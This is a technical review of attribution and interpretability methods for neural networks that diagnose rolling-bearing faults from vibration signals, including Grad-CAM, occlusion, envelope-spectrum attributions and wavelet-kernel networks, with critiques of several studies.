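Both networks end with a layer that gives every position in the last feature maps its own weights. In B, one such layer holds 99% of the weights. A fixed position in the image corresponds to a fixed frequency, so either network can easily learn a rule such as "strong vibration near 3,000 Hz means a small inner-race pit".

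### What Grad-CAM could and couldn't tell them

To see which parts of a spectrogram mattered, Liefstingh and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method from computer vision. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each holding one filter's output at every position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions in a map, and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM computes

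$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The derivative measures how much the class score would rise if one value in the map rose slightly. Averaging the derivatives over each map gives that map a single weight $\alpha_k^c$, and the heat map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero. Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position where they hold 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A position where they hold 1 and 4 gets −0.3, which becomes 0, so the heat map doesn't show evidence against the class.

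The heat maps from both networks highlighted bright horizontal bands in the spectrograms. Liefstingh and colleagues identified these bands as resonances, the frequencies at which the rig's metal naturally vibrates.

But a bearing expert looks at the resonances too, since envelope analysis begins by filtering the signal around one of them. The networks could have been using the rhythm of the bursts inside a band, as an expert would, or only the band's average brightness, and the heat map would mark the same band in both cases. The map is also too coarse to show individual impacts. Network A's map has 37 columns for 500 milliseconds, or one every 13.5 milliseconds, while the balls hit an outer-race pit every 9.3 milliseconds at the rig's speed of about 1,800 revolutions per minute.

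### Removing the rhythm, then the resonances

Liefstingh and colleagues therefore altered the spectrograms in two ways and gave the altered images to the networks.

The first change replaced every value in a frequency row with the row's mean, so a row of 1, 9, 1, 9 became 5, 5, 5, 5. This kept the row's overall brightness but removed any pattern over time, including the impact rhythm that experts rely on.

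The second change scaled each row to the same total energy before taking the logarithm. The row 1, 9, 1, 9 becomes 0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, and so does the row 100, 900, 100, 900. This keeps the pattern over time and removes the differences in strength between frequencies, which contain the resonance profile.

They repeated the experiment on SKF's own recordings of a different bearing at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The recordings covered outer rings with engraved defects of six sizes, from 0.1 to 8 mm, and one bearing without a defect, under four loads. The paper gives the accuracy after each change only in bar charts for each class, so the table describes those results in words.

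| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western, original images | 94.8% correct | 96.9% correct |
| Case Western, rows averaged over time | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Case Western, rows normalised | Fails on most classes | Fails on most classes |
| SKF data, original images (F1) | 0.837 | 0.880 |
| SKF data, healthy class only (F1) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SKF data, rows averaged over time | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
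| SKF data, rows normalised | Drops drastically | Drops drastically |

After the second change, the network still classified some signals correctly in a few Case Western classes, but these results are doubtful. When the researchers gave it a spectrogram of random noise, it confidently classified the noise as the largest outer-race pit, 0.021 inches across. Normalised rows are all equally strong, as they are in noise, so a network that classifies noise this way will get some outer-race signals right by accident.

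Both networks had an F1 of zero on SKF's healthy class, so neither correctly identified a single healthy recording. This result would matter most to a plant, but Liefstingh and colleagues give it little attention. They don't explain it or say how many healthy recordings the test set contained.

### Rig, mounting or damage

Researchers call a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the second name to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading the faces of the people around him. Liefstingh and colleagues' networks seem to have learned a similar shortcut, but some features of the experiment weaken the evidence for this.

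The spectrograms had already blurred most of the rhythm. Their columns are 10.7 milliseconds apart, so the time axis can't show anything that repeats more than about 47 times a second, and the Case Western outer-race and inner-race frequencies are about 107 and 162 Hz. Slower patterns, such as the swelling of inner-race impacts once per shaft turn, would still be visible. Averaging over time therefore removed less than it seems to have. It may also have left some of the fast rhythm in place, since impacts at 162 Hz produce spectral lines 162 Hz apart, or about three rows of the image. The result applies to networks with this common kind of input, and a network with a finer spectrogram might use the rhythm.

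The choice of classes matters too. The size of a pit doesn't change how often the balls hit it. On Case Western, the rhythm of the impacts could at best sort the signals into four groups (ball, inner race, outer race and healthy), but the networks had to tell apart 12 classes. On the SKF data, where every defect was on the outer ring, the rhythm could only separate damaged from healthy. To tell apart the classes within these groups, the networks needed another feature, and the strength of the resonances was available.

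It is also unclear what the resonance profile represents. The profile must differ between classes, because a property of the rig that stays the same in every recording can't help a network tell them apart. Fitting a new bearing means reassembling the rig, which can change how it rings. Liefstingh and colleagues cite Smith and Randall's finding that the assembly of the Case Western rig affected the vibration more than the defects did, but note that a defect can also change the resonances. If defects caused the differences, the networks would have been detecting real damage, though in a form that doesn't carry over to other machines. Normalising the rows removes both effects, so the experiment can't separate them.

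Another result suggests that much of the profile comes from the particular set-up. Liefstingh and colleagues grouped the heat maps for each defect by their patterns, and in the Case Western data the groups matched the sensor positions. The networks had apparently learned a separate profile for each position, so adding sensors gave them more profiles to memorise without teaching them a common sign of the defect.

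Liefstingh and colleagues concluded that their networks would not work on other machines, or on the same machine in another configuration, but they did not test this. Later results from a much larger model support their conclusion. When Zou and colleagues left whole machines out of training, accuracy on the missing machine was below 50% in every case but one. In that case it was 63%, perhaps because the machine shared a bearing type and a shaft speed with the training data. Zou and colleagues list the bearing's model and size, the speed and load, the sensor's position, and the path of the vibration through the machine among the likely causes of the low accuracy.

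### The hydraulic valve

Goodarzi and colleagues checked a network with an occlusion map, which also alters the input but does so one small piece at a time. The program covers a short window of the signal with a constant value, records how much the network's score changes, slides the window along and repeats. The score for a window $W$ is

$$R_W=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus W}),$$

where $f$ is the network's score for its chosen class and $x_{\setminus W}$ is the signal with the window covered. A person has to choose the window's length, the step between positions and the covering value.

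The task was to recognise the state of a hydraulic valve from a pressure curve. The curve has several steps, but only the first drop comes from the valve, and the rest come from the machine's programmed cycle. The best hand-crafted model used four statistics from the moment when the valve switches, so an engineer can confirm that the model uses the right part of the curve.

Goodarzi and colleagues then made occlusion maps for the best network, a convolutional one. They had no correct map to compare against, so they used what they knew from the classical methods to help interpret the results. They tried window lengths and steps from 5 to 1,000 samples, limiting the length so that a window would not cover two transitions of the curve. They preferred short windows, which could pinpoint a feature. The position and height of the map's peak varied with the settings, but the maps all highlighted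 a similar region.

This is weak evidence about what the network had learned. The agreement across settings is some evidence that it used the switching moment, since a network that ignored that moment would probably not produce a stable peak there. But the search used prior knowledge of the location and shape of the important part of the curve, so the map isn't an independent check of whether the network had found it. Goodarzi and colleagues don't say what score the search optimised. A stronger test would have been to replace the switching region with the same region from a valve in another state and check whether the network's output changed.

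A window is easier to choose when physics supplies its length. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses 64 samples for electrical signals because that is exactly one cycle of the 50 Hz mains. It also cites earlier work in which occlusion gave the most physically consistent maps of the standard methods. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) points out that in intensive care nobody knows how long a warning sign of circulatory failure lasts, so there is no such guide to how long the window should be.

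Bearing vibration poses a further problem because the evidence of a fault repeats. Half a second of the Case Western signal contains more than 50 outer-race impacts. If a window hides one or two, the rhythm is still present in the others, so the score may hardly change even if the network depends on that rhythm. Every window then looks unimportant. Averaging each row over time, as Liefstingh and colleagues did, affects all the impacts at once.

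Their changes also tested a claim that could have failed, since accuracy would have dropped after the first change if the networks had relied on variation over time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats a complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that heat maps and similar explanations are often used as descriptive aids, without a testable claim about how a model works.

The drop in accuracy on normalised spectrograms is harder to interpret than the lack of one on time-averaged images. The networks had not been trained on normalised spectrograms, so they might have failed partly because the images were unfamiliar. The time-averaged images were unfamiliar too, but the networks could still classify them. Liefstingh and colleagues could have resolved this by training a new network on normalised images. If it had done well, the spectrograms would have contained usable signs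 of damage that the original networks did not use.

### Checking heat maps against known answers

Recent studies have tested attribution methods against an independent standard for the right answer. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) used sound recordings from 14 types of machine and a network that detects abnormal sounds. They removed one of five frequency bands at a time and measured how much the network's anomaly score changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the importance each attribution method assigned to the bands. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the bands correctly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to their effect.

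| Method | How it scores the input | All machines | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in output when a patch is covered | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | 0.536 | −0.054 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up from a silent input to the real one | 0.530 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.400 | 0.311 |

On the bearing, Grad-CAM's scores were unrelated to the bands that affected the network. Liefstingh and colleagues had started with Grad-CAM, so they were right not to rely on it alone. Occlusion did best partly because the standard used in the test also removes part of the input and measures the change, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge.

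More specifically, many attribution methods wrongly follow the height of the signal. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained four networks on heart recordings, one for each of four conditions. Medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat reveals each condition. For reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, it is a low stretch between two tall waves. Random scores would place 38.1% of their weight on that stretch. A widely used form of layer-wise relevance propagation placed 4.6% there, while a variant placed 63.8% there for the same network.

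Many of these methods multiply the network's gradient at each sample by the sample's value. If the gradient is 0.1 at a peak of height 10 and 0.5 at a quiet sample of height 1, the peak gets a score of 1 and the quiet sample gets 0.5, although the network is five times as sensitive to the quiet sample. The variant multiplies the gradient by only the sign of the value, so height no longer scales the score. Of the 13 methods that Gumpfer and colleagues tested, nine did worse than random scores on at least one condition.

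The same bias could easily mislead an engineer into thinking that a network had found a bearing fault. The tallest samples in a damaged bearing's signal are often the impacts, so a method that favours tall samples would mark them whether or not the network used them. Gumpfer and colleagues compared the scores with guidelines but did not test what their networks used. They caution that if every method marked samples outside the guideline's region, it would be unclear whether the network had learned a shortcut or the methods shared a bias.

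Simulated signals avoid this problem, since the researcher knows where the evidence is. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reports that no method it tested on time series came close to the true pattern, though RISE and LIME, which perturb the input, did better than the rest. In *CS-SHAP* (2025), Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP applied to the raw signal both performed poorly on simulated machine faults, because the impacts came at different moments in each example. Versions that scored frequencies instead did much better. The paper introduces one of these versions, but its explanation for the poor results is plausible for any raw vibration signal. On real vibration from an unbalanced motor running at many speeds, *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection* found that each method only partly succeeded in highlighting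 the relevant features and leaving out the rest.

Tests that alter the input also have a weakness. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared five attribution methods on four data sets and found that the same alteration can affect classes very differently. This could happen with SKF's network, which classified noise as a large outer-race pit. Making a signal noisier would lower the score for most faults but might not lower it for that one. If it didn't, a researcher who relied on the score would conclude that the altered part did not matter for large outer-race pits.

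Another approach is to make the network produce a number that an engineer can check. The model in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) predicts the characteristic fault frequency as well as the type of fault. An engineer can calculate the correct frequency from the fault type, the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed, so the prediction is easier to judge than a heat map. However, a network that recognised the fault type from the rig's resonances could learn to output the matching frequency for each speed without measuring the interval between impacts.

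## Translating a network's reasons into the envelope spectrum

Liefstingh and colleagues worked with spectrograms, which have a frequency axis. Many networks instead take the raw vibration signal as input, so an attribution method gives one score per time sample. Decker and colleagues, of Siemens and LMU Munich, converted such scores to the envelope spectrum and used them to measure how closely three networks' decisions followed an engineer's reasoning. The conversion is exact, but it can only confirm that a network uses signs of damage that engineers already know, and the networks were most useful on faults without those signs.

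### Why scores on raw samples are hard to read

*Time series saliency maps* by Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) shows the problem in a small example with a network whose workings are fully known. The network distinguishes sine waves of about 1 Hz from those of about 4 Hz, using one filter for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another for those above. Integrated Gradients, applied to the samples, highlights points at regular intervals along the wave, but a reader can't tell from these that the network uses frequency. The same method applied to the frequencies puts the whole score at 1 Hz or at 4 Hz.

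Bearing signals are even harder to interpret because each sample mixes the ringing of the metal with noise and vibration from other parts. The sign of a fault is the interval between impacts, which a single sample can't show.

Kechris and colleagues also tested a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequency components with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for deleting the 3% of samples with the highest scores and 9 for deleting random frequency components. Part of the gap between frequency components and samples arises because a pulse signal concentrates its energy in a few frequencies but spreads it over many samples.

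### From the signal to the envelope spectrum and back

Scoring envelope frequencies requires rewriting the network's input in terms of them without losing any information. The derivation takes four steps.

1. As in envelope analysis, combine the signal $x$ with its Hilbert transform $\hat x$ into $x+j\hat x$.
2. Write each complex number as a length and an angle. The length $e=\sqrt{x^2+\hat x^2}$ is the envelope, and the angle $\theta$ is the phase. The real part gives $x=e\cos\theta$. If $x=3$ and $\hat x=4$, for example, then $e=5$, $\cos\theta=0.6$ and $e\cos\theta=3$.
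3. Compute the envelope spectrum, $z=\mathcal F(e)$. The Fourier transform is reversible, so $e=\mathcal F^{-1}(z)$.
4. Substitute this into step 2:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(z)\cos\theta.$$

The envelope spectrum and the phase together therefore reproduce the signal exactly. If $f$ is the trained network, the function

$$\tilde f(z)=f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)\cos\theta\big)$$

gives the same output as $f(x)$, but its input is the envelope spectrum. Decker and colleagues hold the phase constant, so each sample is a weighted sum of the values in $z$. The conversion amounts to one extra layer with known weights in front of the network, and any attribution method for networks can work through it. By the chain rule, the sensitivity to envelope frequency $k$ is

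$$\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial z_k}=\frac1N\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x[m]}\,\cos\theta[m]\;e^{j2\pi km/N}.$$

Multiplying by $\cos\theta$ takes the fast ringing out of the network's sensitivities, and the sum measures how strongly the remainder repeats at frequency $k$.

Howard's example is a 5 kHz tone whose amplitude rises and falls 500 times a second. Its envelope spectrum has lines at 0 and 500 Hz, and the 5 kHz frequency is in the phase. Setting the 500 Hz line to zero leaves a steady tone, but setting the 0 Hz line to zero leaves an "envelope" that is negative half the time, which is impossible for a real envelope. Methods that remove components, such as LIME and SHAP, can therefore test the network on signals that no bearing produces.

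Because the phase gets no score, the result can't show whether a network relies on the ringing frequency, as the SKF team's networks may have done. The values in $z$ are complex numbers, but standard attribution methods expect real ones, and Decker and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. Kechris and colleagues later extended Integrated Gradients to complex inputs and proved that the scores still add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the signal and for a baseline such as silence.

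### Two scores for agreement with an engineer

Decker and colleagues treated the BPFO and ten harmonics as the informative frequencies for an outer-race fault, with a margin of 2% to allow for slip. If $\phi_i$ is the attribution for envelope frequency $i$ and $I$ is the informative set, their two scores are the informative attribution share (IAS) and the informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR):

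$$\text{IAS}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|},\qquad \text{ISNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}\phi_i^2}.$$

Suppose the BPFO has an attribution of 4, its double has 2, and four other frequencies have 1 each. The IAS is 6/10, or 0.6, and the ISNR is $10\log_{10}(20/4)$, about 7 decibels. If the four other frequencies are replaced by 600 with attributions of 0.02 each, the IAS falls to 6/18, or 0.33, because the many tiny attributions add up. The ISNR rises to $10\log_{10}(20/0.24)$, about 19 decibels, because squaring makes them negligible. Decker and colleagues added the ISNR for this reason.

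Neither score accounts for sign, so a network that treated a peak at the BPFO as evidence of a healthy bearing would score as high as one that treated it as evidence of a fault.

The scores are also hard to interpret without a chance level, which the study doesn't give. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the BPFO of the Paderborn bearing is 76.3 Hz, and the informative bands cover about 200 Hz in total. An even spread of attributions over the whole envelope spectrum, up to 32 kHz, would give an IAS of about 0.006, while an even spread below 850 Hz would give about 0.24.

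### Three networks and a rule on the Paderborn bearings

Decker and colleagues used vibration recordings from six healthy Paderborn bearings, six with artificial outer-race damage and five with real outer-race damage from accelerated life tests. They cut these into quarter-second signals and trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a fully connected network to separate healthy signals from artificial faults at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They then tested the networks on real faults at the same speed and at 900 revolutions per minute.

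A rule written for comparison roughly imitates an engineer. It computes the envelope spectrum and reports a fault if the share of energy at the BPFO and its multiples exceeds a threshold, but it skips the band-pass filter an engineer would normally apply first.

Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and recall is the fraction of faults found. F1 combines the two and is calculated here from the published precision and recall.

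| Model | Training data: precision, recall (F1) | Real faults: precision, recall (F1) | Real faults, new speed: precision, recall (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.992, 0.999 (1.00) | 0.988, 0.956 (0.97) | 0.994, 0.581 (0.73) |
| LSTM | 0.995, 0.993 (0.99) | 0.991, 0.814 (0.89) | 0.996, 0.524 (0.69) |
| Fully connected network | 0.980, 0.996 (0.99) | 0.958, 0.639 (0.77) | 0.487, 0.462 (0.47) |
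| Engineer's rule | 0.949, 0.815 (0.88) | 0.701, 0.751 (0.73) | 0.657, 0.844 (0.74) |

On real faults, the convolutional network did much better than the rule. At the new speed they tied on F1, but the network raised almost no false alarms and missed 42% of the faults, while the rule missed 16% and a third of its alarms were false. The fully connected network's F1 at that speed was below 0.62, the score from calling every signal faulty.

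The comparison is biased in both directions. One bias favours the rule, because Decker and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each data set, including both test sets, to maximise its F1. A factory has no labels for future faults, so it couldn't choose the threshold this way, and the rule would do worse in use.

The networks had an advantage because every healthy test signal came from a bearing they had trained on. The Paderborn dataset has 20 four-second recordings of each bearing under each operating condition, and three of the conditions run at 1,500 revolutions per minute. That gives 960 quarter-second signals per bearing at that speed. About 48% of the 10,950 training signals, or roughly 5,250, were healthy. Five bearings could supply only 4,800, so all six healthy bearings must have been in the training set, assuming that the signals did not overlap. The number of faulty signals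 fits this assumption, since six damaged bearings would supply 5,760 and the training set has about 5,700. A network could therefore have scored well by recognising the six healthy bearings and classifying everything else as faulty.

### How far the alignment scores predicted performance

If the convolutional network had relied on that shortcut, its attributions should not cluster at the BPFO. To check this, Decker and colleagues took 200 signals from the training set and 200 from the new speed that each network had classified as faulty, and computed both scores with four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP (a related gradient-based method), Shapley values and LIME. They computed separate scores for the training faults that the rule could detect and those it missed.

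On the detectable faults, the convolutional network had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and the fully connected network. Their F1 scores on real faults followed the same order, at 0.97, 0.89 and 0.77. In one real fault signal, the convolutional network's attributions peaked at the BPFO, while the fully connected network missed the fault and its attributions fell on several unrelated peaks. Decker and colleagues conclude that alignment can help people choose among models with similar training scores and anticipate how they will generalise.

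There is little evidence for this. Three networks can be ranked in six ways, so a match would happen by chance one time in six, and all the data came from one test rig. The rule is also a counterexample. It uses only the BPFO and its multiples, so it has the highest possible alignment, yet it did worse on real faults than all three networks.

The result at the new speed is weaker still, because more than half of the signals that the fully connected network classified as faulty were healthy. A healthy bearing should have no peak at the BPFO, so the network's alignment score, again the lowest, is partly due to the signals in its sample.

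A high score at the fault frequency does not prove that a network uses the rhythm of the impacts. If a network computed only the mean square of the signal, Integrated Gradients, starting from silence, would give each envelope frequency a score proportional to its squared height. For Howard's tone, the network's output would be 0.5625, of which the 0 Hz line would get 0.5 and the 500 Hz line 0.0625. If the envelope were instead 1 for a tenth of the interval between impacts and 0 for the rest, the fault frequency and its multiples would get 90% of the score, although the network measures only loudness.

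This affects one of the study's main results, that all three networks had much higher alignment on detectable faults. The rule detects a fault when much of the envelope's energy is at the BPFO, and the imaginary network's scores would be concentrated there too. Some of the difference in alignment between detectable and other faults is therefore built in. This effect can't explain why two networks had different attributions for the same signal, so comparing the networks gives better evidence that the convolutional network had learned something like an engineer's method.

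### Faults the rule can't detect

For the faults the rule missed, the IAS was low and the ISNR was negative, so frequencies outside the informative set received more of the squared attribution than those inside it. Decker and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks use other characteristics when the classic symptoms are missing. They want a trustworthy model to rely on the BPFO when it is visible and still perform well when it isn't.

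But a plant would want the network for exactly these faults. The rule found 75% of the real faults and the convolutional network 96%, so the network caught some that the rule missed, amounting to at least a fifth of all real faults. For those, an engineer has only the accuracy figure to judge the network by. The network may have found a weak sign of damage that engineers don't know, or it may have memorised individual bearings, which is easy to do on the training signals that Decker and colleagues used to measure this alignment. A low alignment score is consistent with both explanations, so agreement on the visible faults doesn't show that the network's decisions on the others are sound.

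The study used a threshold and a list of frequencies in place of an engineer. An engineer looking at the same attributions might have recognised other signs of damage, such as sidebands or a familiar ringing frequency.

General research on attribution gives little reason to think that experts could fill this gap by studying attributions more closely. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to depend on artefacts they had planted in the data. The explanations they tested did not reliably reveal an artefact if the user didn't already know what to look for. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown artefacts.

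Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both of which Decker and colleagues used, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

The check in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, which compares a network's predicted fault frequency with the calculated one, has the same blind spot. On Paderborn data, the size of the mismatch separated wrong diagnoses from correct ones with an AUROC of 97.0%, against 98.3% for the network's ordinary confidence score. On a second data set, it reached 87.1% against 96.9%. The check did add information among diagnoses with a confidence above 0.99, where 7 of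 the 905 with a mismatch over 10 Hz were wrong, against 7 of the other 15,960.

The check does not cover faulty bearings classified as healthy, of which there were 182 in one test run. It also misses errors in which the fault type and the frequency are wrong together. Each Paderborn signal lasted 16 milliseconds, and outer-race impacts come 13.1 milliseconds apart, so the network could hardly have measured how often they occurred. The study suggests that the network relied on features such as how the ringing decays, so the predicted frequency is not an independent measurement.

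### Removing the fault frequency

Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026) used repeated runs on altered inputs in *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*. They also used Paderborn bearings and the change from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, but kept every test bearing, including the healthy ones, out of training. Their main model was a Fourier neural operator, a network that works on the frequencies of its input. It used one-second envelopes to classify bearings as healthy, outer-race fault or inner-race fault, so guessing would score 33%.

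A network trained at the higher speed scored 36% at the lower one and classified nearly everything as healthy. The BPFO had moved from 76.3 to 45.8 Hz, a frequency the network had not learned to use. This may explain the low recall of Decker and colleagues' networks at 900 revolutions per minute. It also shows that alignment scores measured at a single speed can't distinguish a network that follows the BPFO from one that always relies on frequencies near 76 Hz, because both would score equally high.

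Nagaswetha and Pathak then resampled the envelope by shaft angle instead of time, a standard technique called order tracking. Outer-race impacts then came 3.05 times per turn at any speed, and accuracy rose to 61%. It reached 95% when training also pulled the network's features for unlabelled signals at the new speed towards those for the old speed. The same training step without order tracking gave 71%. A convolutional network stayed near chance either way. Order tracking depends on knowing the shaft speed. An error of 1% in the speed cut accuracy from 61% to 51%, and an error of 2% removed the gain.

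To test whether the operator used the BPFO, they set a narrow band around 3.05 impacts per turn to zero in its input. The share of outer-race faults it recognised fell from 74% to 33%, and to zero in two of the three divisions of the bearings. Removing bands that contained no fault energy changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Every envelope had the same variance, so the network couldn't have sorted the signals by loudness, as the imaginary network above does. These results are stronger evidence of reliance on the BPFO than an attribution peak. But the network's input was already the envelope, so the results don't show that a network would find the rhythm in a raw signal.

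### Ringing frequency and repetition rate together

*CS-SHAP* addresses the missing ringing frequency. Its transform squares the magnitudes of a short-time Fourier transform, then takes a second Fourier transform along the time axis. This gives a map with the ringing frequency on one axis and the repetition rate on the other. The method keeps the phases of the short-time transform so that it can rebuild the signal, as Decker and colleagues did with the phase of the envelope.

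In a Case Western outer-race signal, two ringing bands, at 2.87 and 3.4 kHz, both pulse at the BPFO. SHAP scores in the envelope spectrum assigned importance to the BPFO but could not show which band mattered. The map assigned more importance to the 3.4 kHz band.

For a healthy bearing, the envelope scores showed no important repetition rate. Scores on the ordinary spectrum showed that the network had relied mainly on a steady line at 360 Hz. *CS-SHAP* labels this line as the number of rolling elements times the shaft rate of 30 Hz, and gives that number as 12. But the two race frequencies in the same paper, 107.55 and 162.45 Hz, add up to 270 Hz, which is nine times the shaft rate, so the bearing has nine balls. The line is the twelfth multiple of the shaft rate and may come from the motor or the rig. A short calculation thus rules out the label, as it does for the cage frequency in the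 Wide Learning study. *CS-SHAP* acknowledges that checks of this kind often rest on subjective judgement because real signals have no known correct explanation.

Other recent work treats the choice of domain as part of the explanation. *CENDRe* (2026) inserts a reversible transform in the same way to describe concepts inside a network by frequency. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) gives examples of forecasting models that used both the latest value and a seasonal cycle. Scores over time showed only the latest value, and scores over frequency showed only the seasonal cycle. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen domain produces clean but misleading maps. This happens because the scores must add up to a fixed total, so if the real reason lies outside the domain, its share is assigned to whatever the domain contains.

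### Measuring similarity to hand-crafted features

Another approach skips the input and compares the learned features with hand-crafted ones directly. Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, tried this on music, where highlighting parts of a spectrogram tells a listener little about who composed the piece. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the learned features and $Y$ the hand-crafted ones, with one row per recording and each column shifted to an average of zero. The similarity is

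$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With one feature on each side, this is the squared correlation.

With more than one feature, the similarity depends on their relative sizes. For example, a hand-crafted feature might have the values (1, 1, −1, −1) on four recordings, while a network has two features, one identical to it and the other (1, −1, 1, −1). The similarity is $16/(5.66\times4)$, about 0.71. If the network's second feature is three times as large, the similarity drops to 0.11, although the network still contains an exact copy of the hand-crafted feature.

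Yanchenko and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to recognise instrument families from single notes, composers from symphonies, and orchestras from recordings of Beethoven. They then fitted a simple classifier to the hand-crafted features and to the features from the networks' last convolutional layer.

| Features | Instrument | Composer | Orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.5% | 25.2% | 10.4% |
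| Mean power | 66.8% | 27.5% | 12.9% |
| Four hand-crafted features combined | 84.1% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Standard convolutional network | 96.4% | 72.4% | 82.3% |

The network's features beat the hand-crafted ones by 8 to 12 percentage points. On the orchestra task, the network's features were most similar to mean power and to an average of wavelet coefficients. The wavelet feature alone identified 74% of the orchestras, but mean power did little better than guessing. A network's features can therefore closely resemble a hand-crafted feature that is nearly useless for the task.

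Networks with random weights had last-layer features more similar to the hand-crafted ones than trained networks did, so learning did not produce the similarity either. A filter that slides along a spectrogram computes something like a wavelet coefficient whatever its weights are. Training moved the features away from such coefficients while accuracy rose.

Comparing hand-crafted features with a network's own was more useful for finding what the network lacked. Adding mean power to the network's features on the orchestra task left accuracy at 82.3%, while adding all four hand-crafted features, which resembled the network's less, raised it to 84.2%. An engineer could run the same test on a bearing network by adding the height of the envelope spectrum at each fault frequency. If accuracy on new bearings rose, the network had missed some of the information in those heights.

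## Networks built from signal-processing steps

The methods described so far explain a network after training. Researchers have also built networks in which some of the fitted numbers have a known meaning from the start, such as the frequency of a filter, the exponent of a statistic or the condition of a named part. An engineer can check those numbers directly. How useful the check is depends on how much of the network comes after them and on whether the network was tested on machines absent from its training data.

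### Wavelet filters with a learned scale

An ordinary convolutional layer fits every weight of every filter separately. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, replaced the weights of the first layer with the values of a formula. One version uses the real part of the Morlet wavelet:

$$\psi_{u,s}(t)=\frac{C}{\sqrt s}\,e^{-\frac{(t-u)^2}{2s^2}}\cos\!\left(5\,\frac{t-u}{s}\right),$$

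where $C$ is a constant. Training changes only the scale $s$ and the shift $u$ of each filter. Their first layer has 100 filters of 16 weights. An ordinary layer of that size fits 1,700 numbers, including one constant per filter, and the wavelet layer fits 200.

The scale is the number worth reading. The shift only moves the wavelet within its window, and the network slides each filter along the whole signal anyway. If $s$ is in samples and $f_s$ is the sampling rate, the filter's centre frequency is

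$$f_c=\frac{5f_s}{2\pi s}.$$

A filter with a scale of 2.81 samples has a centre frequency of 3.4 kHz at 12,000 samples per second. *CS-SHAP* found a ringing band at 3.4 kHz in a Case Western outer-race signal, so an engineer could recognise this filter as tuned to that resonance.

The match is rough because a Morlet filter responds to a range of frequencies, with a standard deviation of one fifth of its centre frequency. Here the standard deviation is 680 Hz. The same signal had a second ringing band at 2.87 kHz, and the filter would respond to it at about 74% of full strength. The scale therefore shows which frequency region a filter covers but can't separate two neighbouring resonances.

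Li and colleagues plotted the filters before and after training, and the filters' outputs for one signal, but did not compare any learned scale with a resonance. Their 16-sample filters were also too short for low resonances. At 96,000 samples per second, 16 samples last 0.17 milliseconds, which is one cycle at 6 kHz. A wavelet tuned to 3 kHz would need a scale of about 25 samples, so most of it would fall outside the filter.

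They tested several shapes for the first layer on seven conditions of a tapered roller bearing and seven of a helical gear.

| Filters in the first layer | Bearing | Gear |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 86.7% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary, every weight fitted | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| Mexican hat wavelet | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| Morlet wavelet | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Laplace wavelet | 99.9% | 97.6% |

The Laplace wavelet starts abruptly and dies away, like metal ringing after an impact. On the bearing, it beat the Morlet wavelet by 7 points, while the Morlet wavelet beat ordinary filters by only 3. Much of the gain therefore came from a person choosing a shape that suits impacts, as engineers do when they design features by hand.

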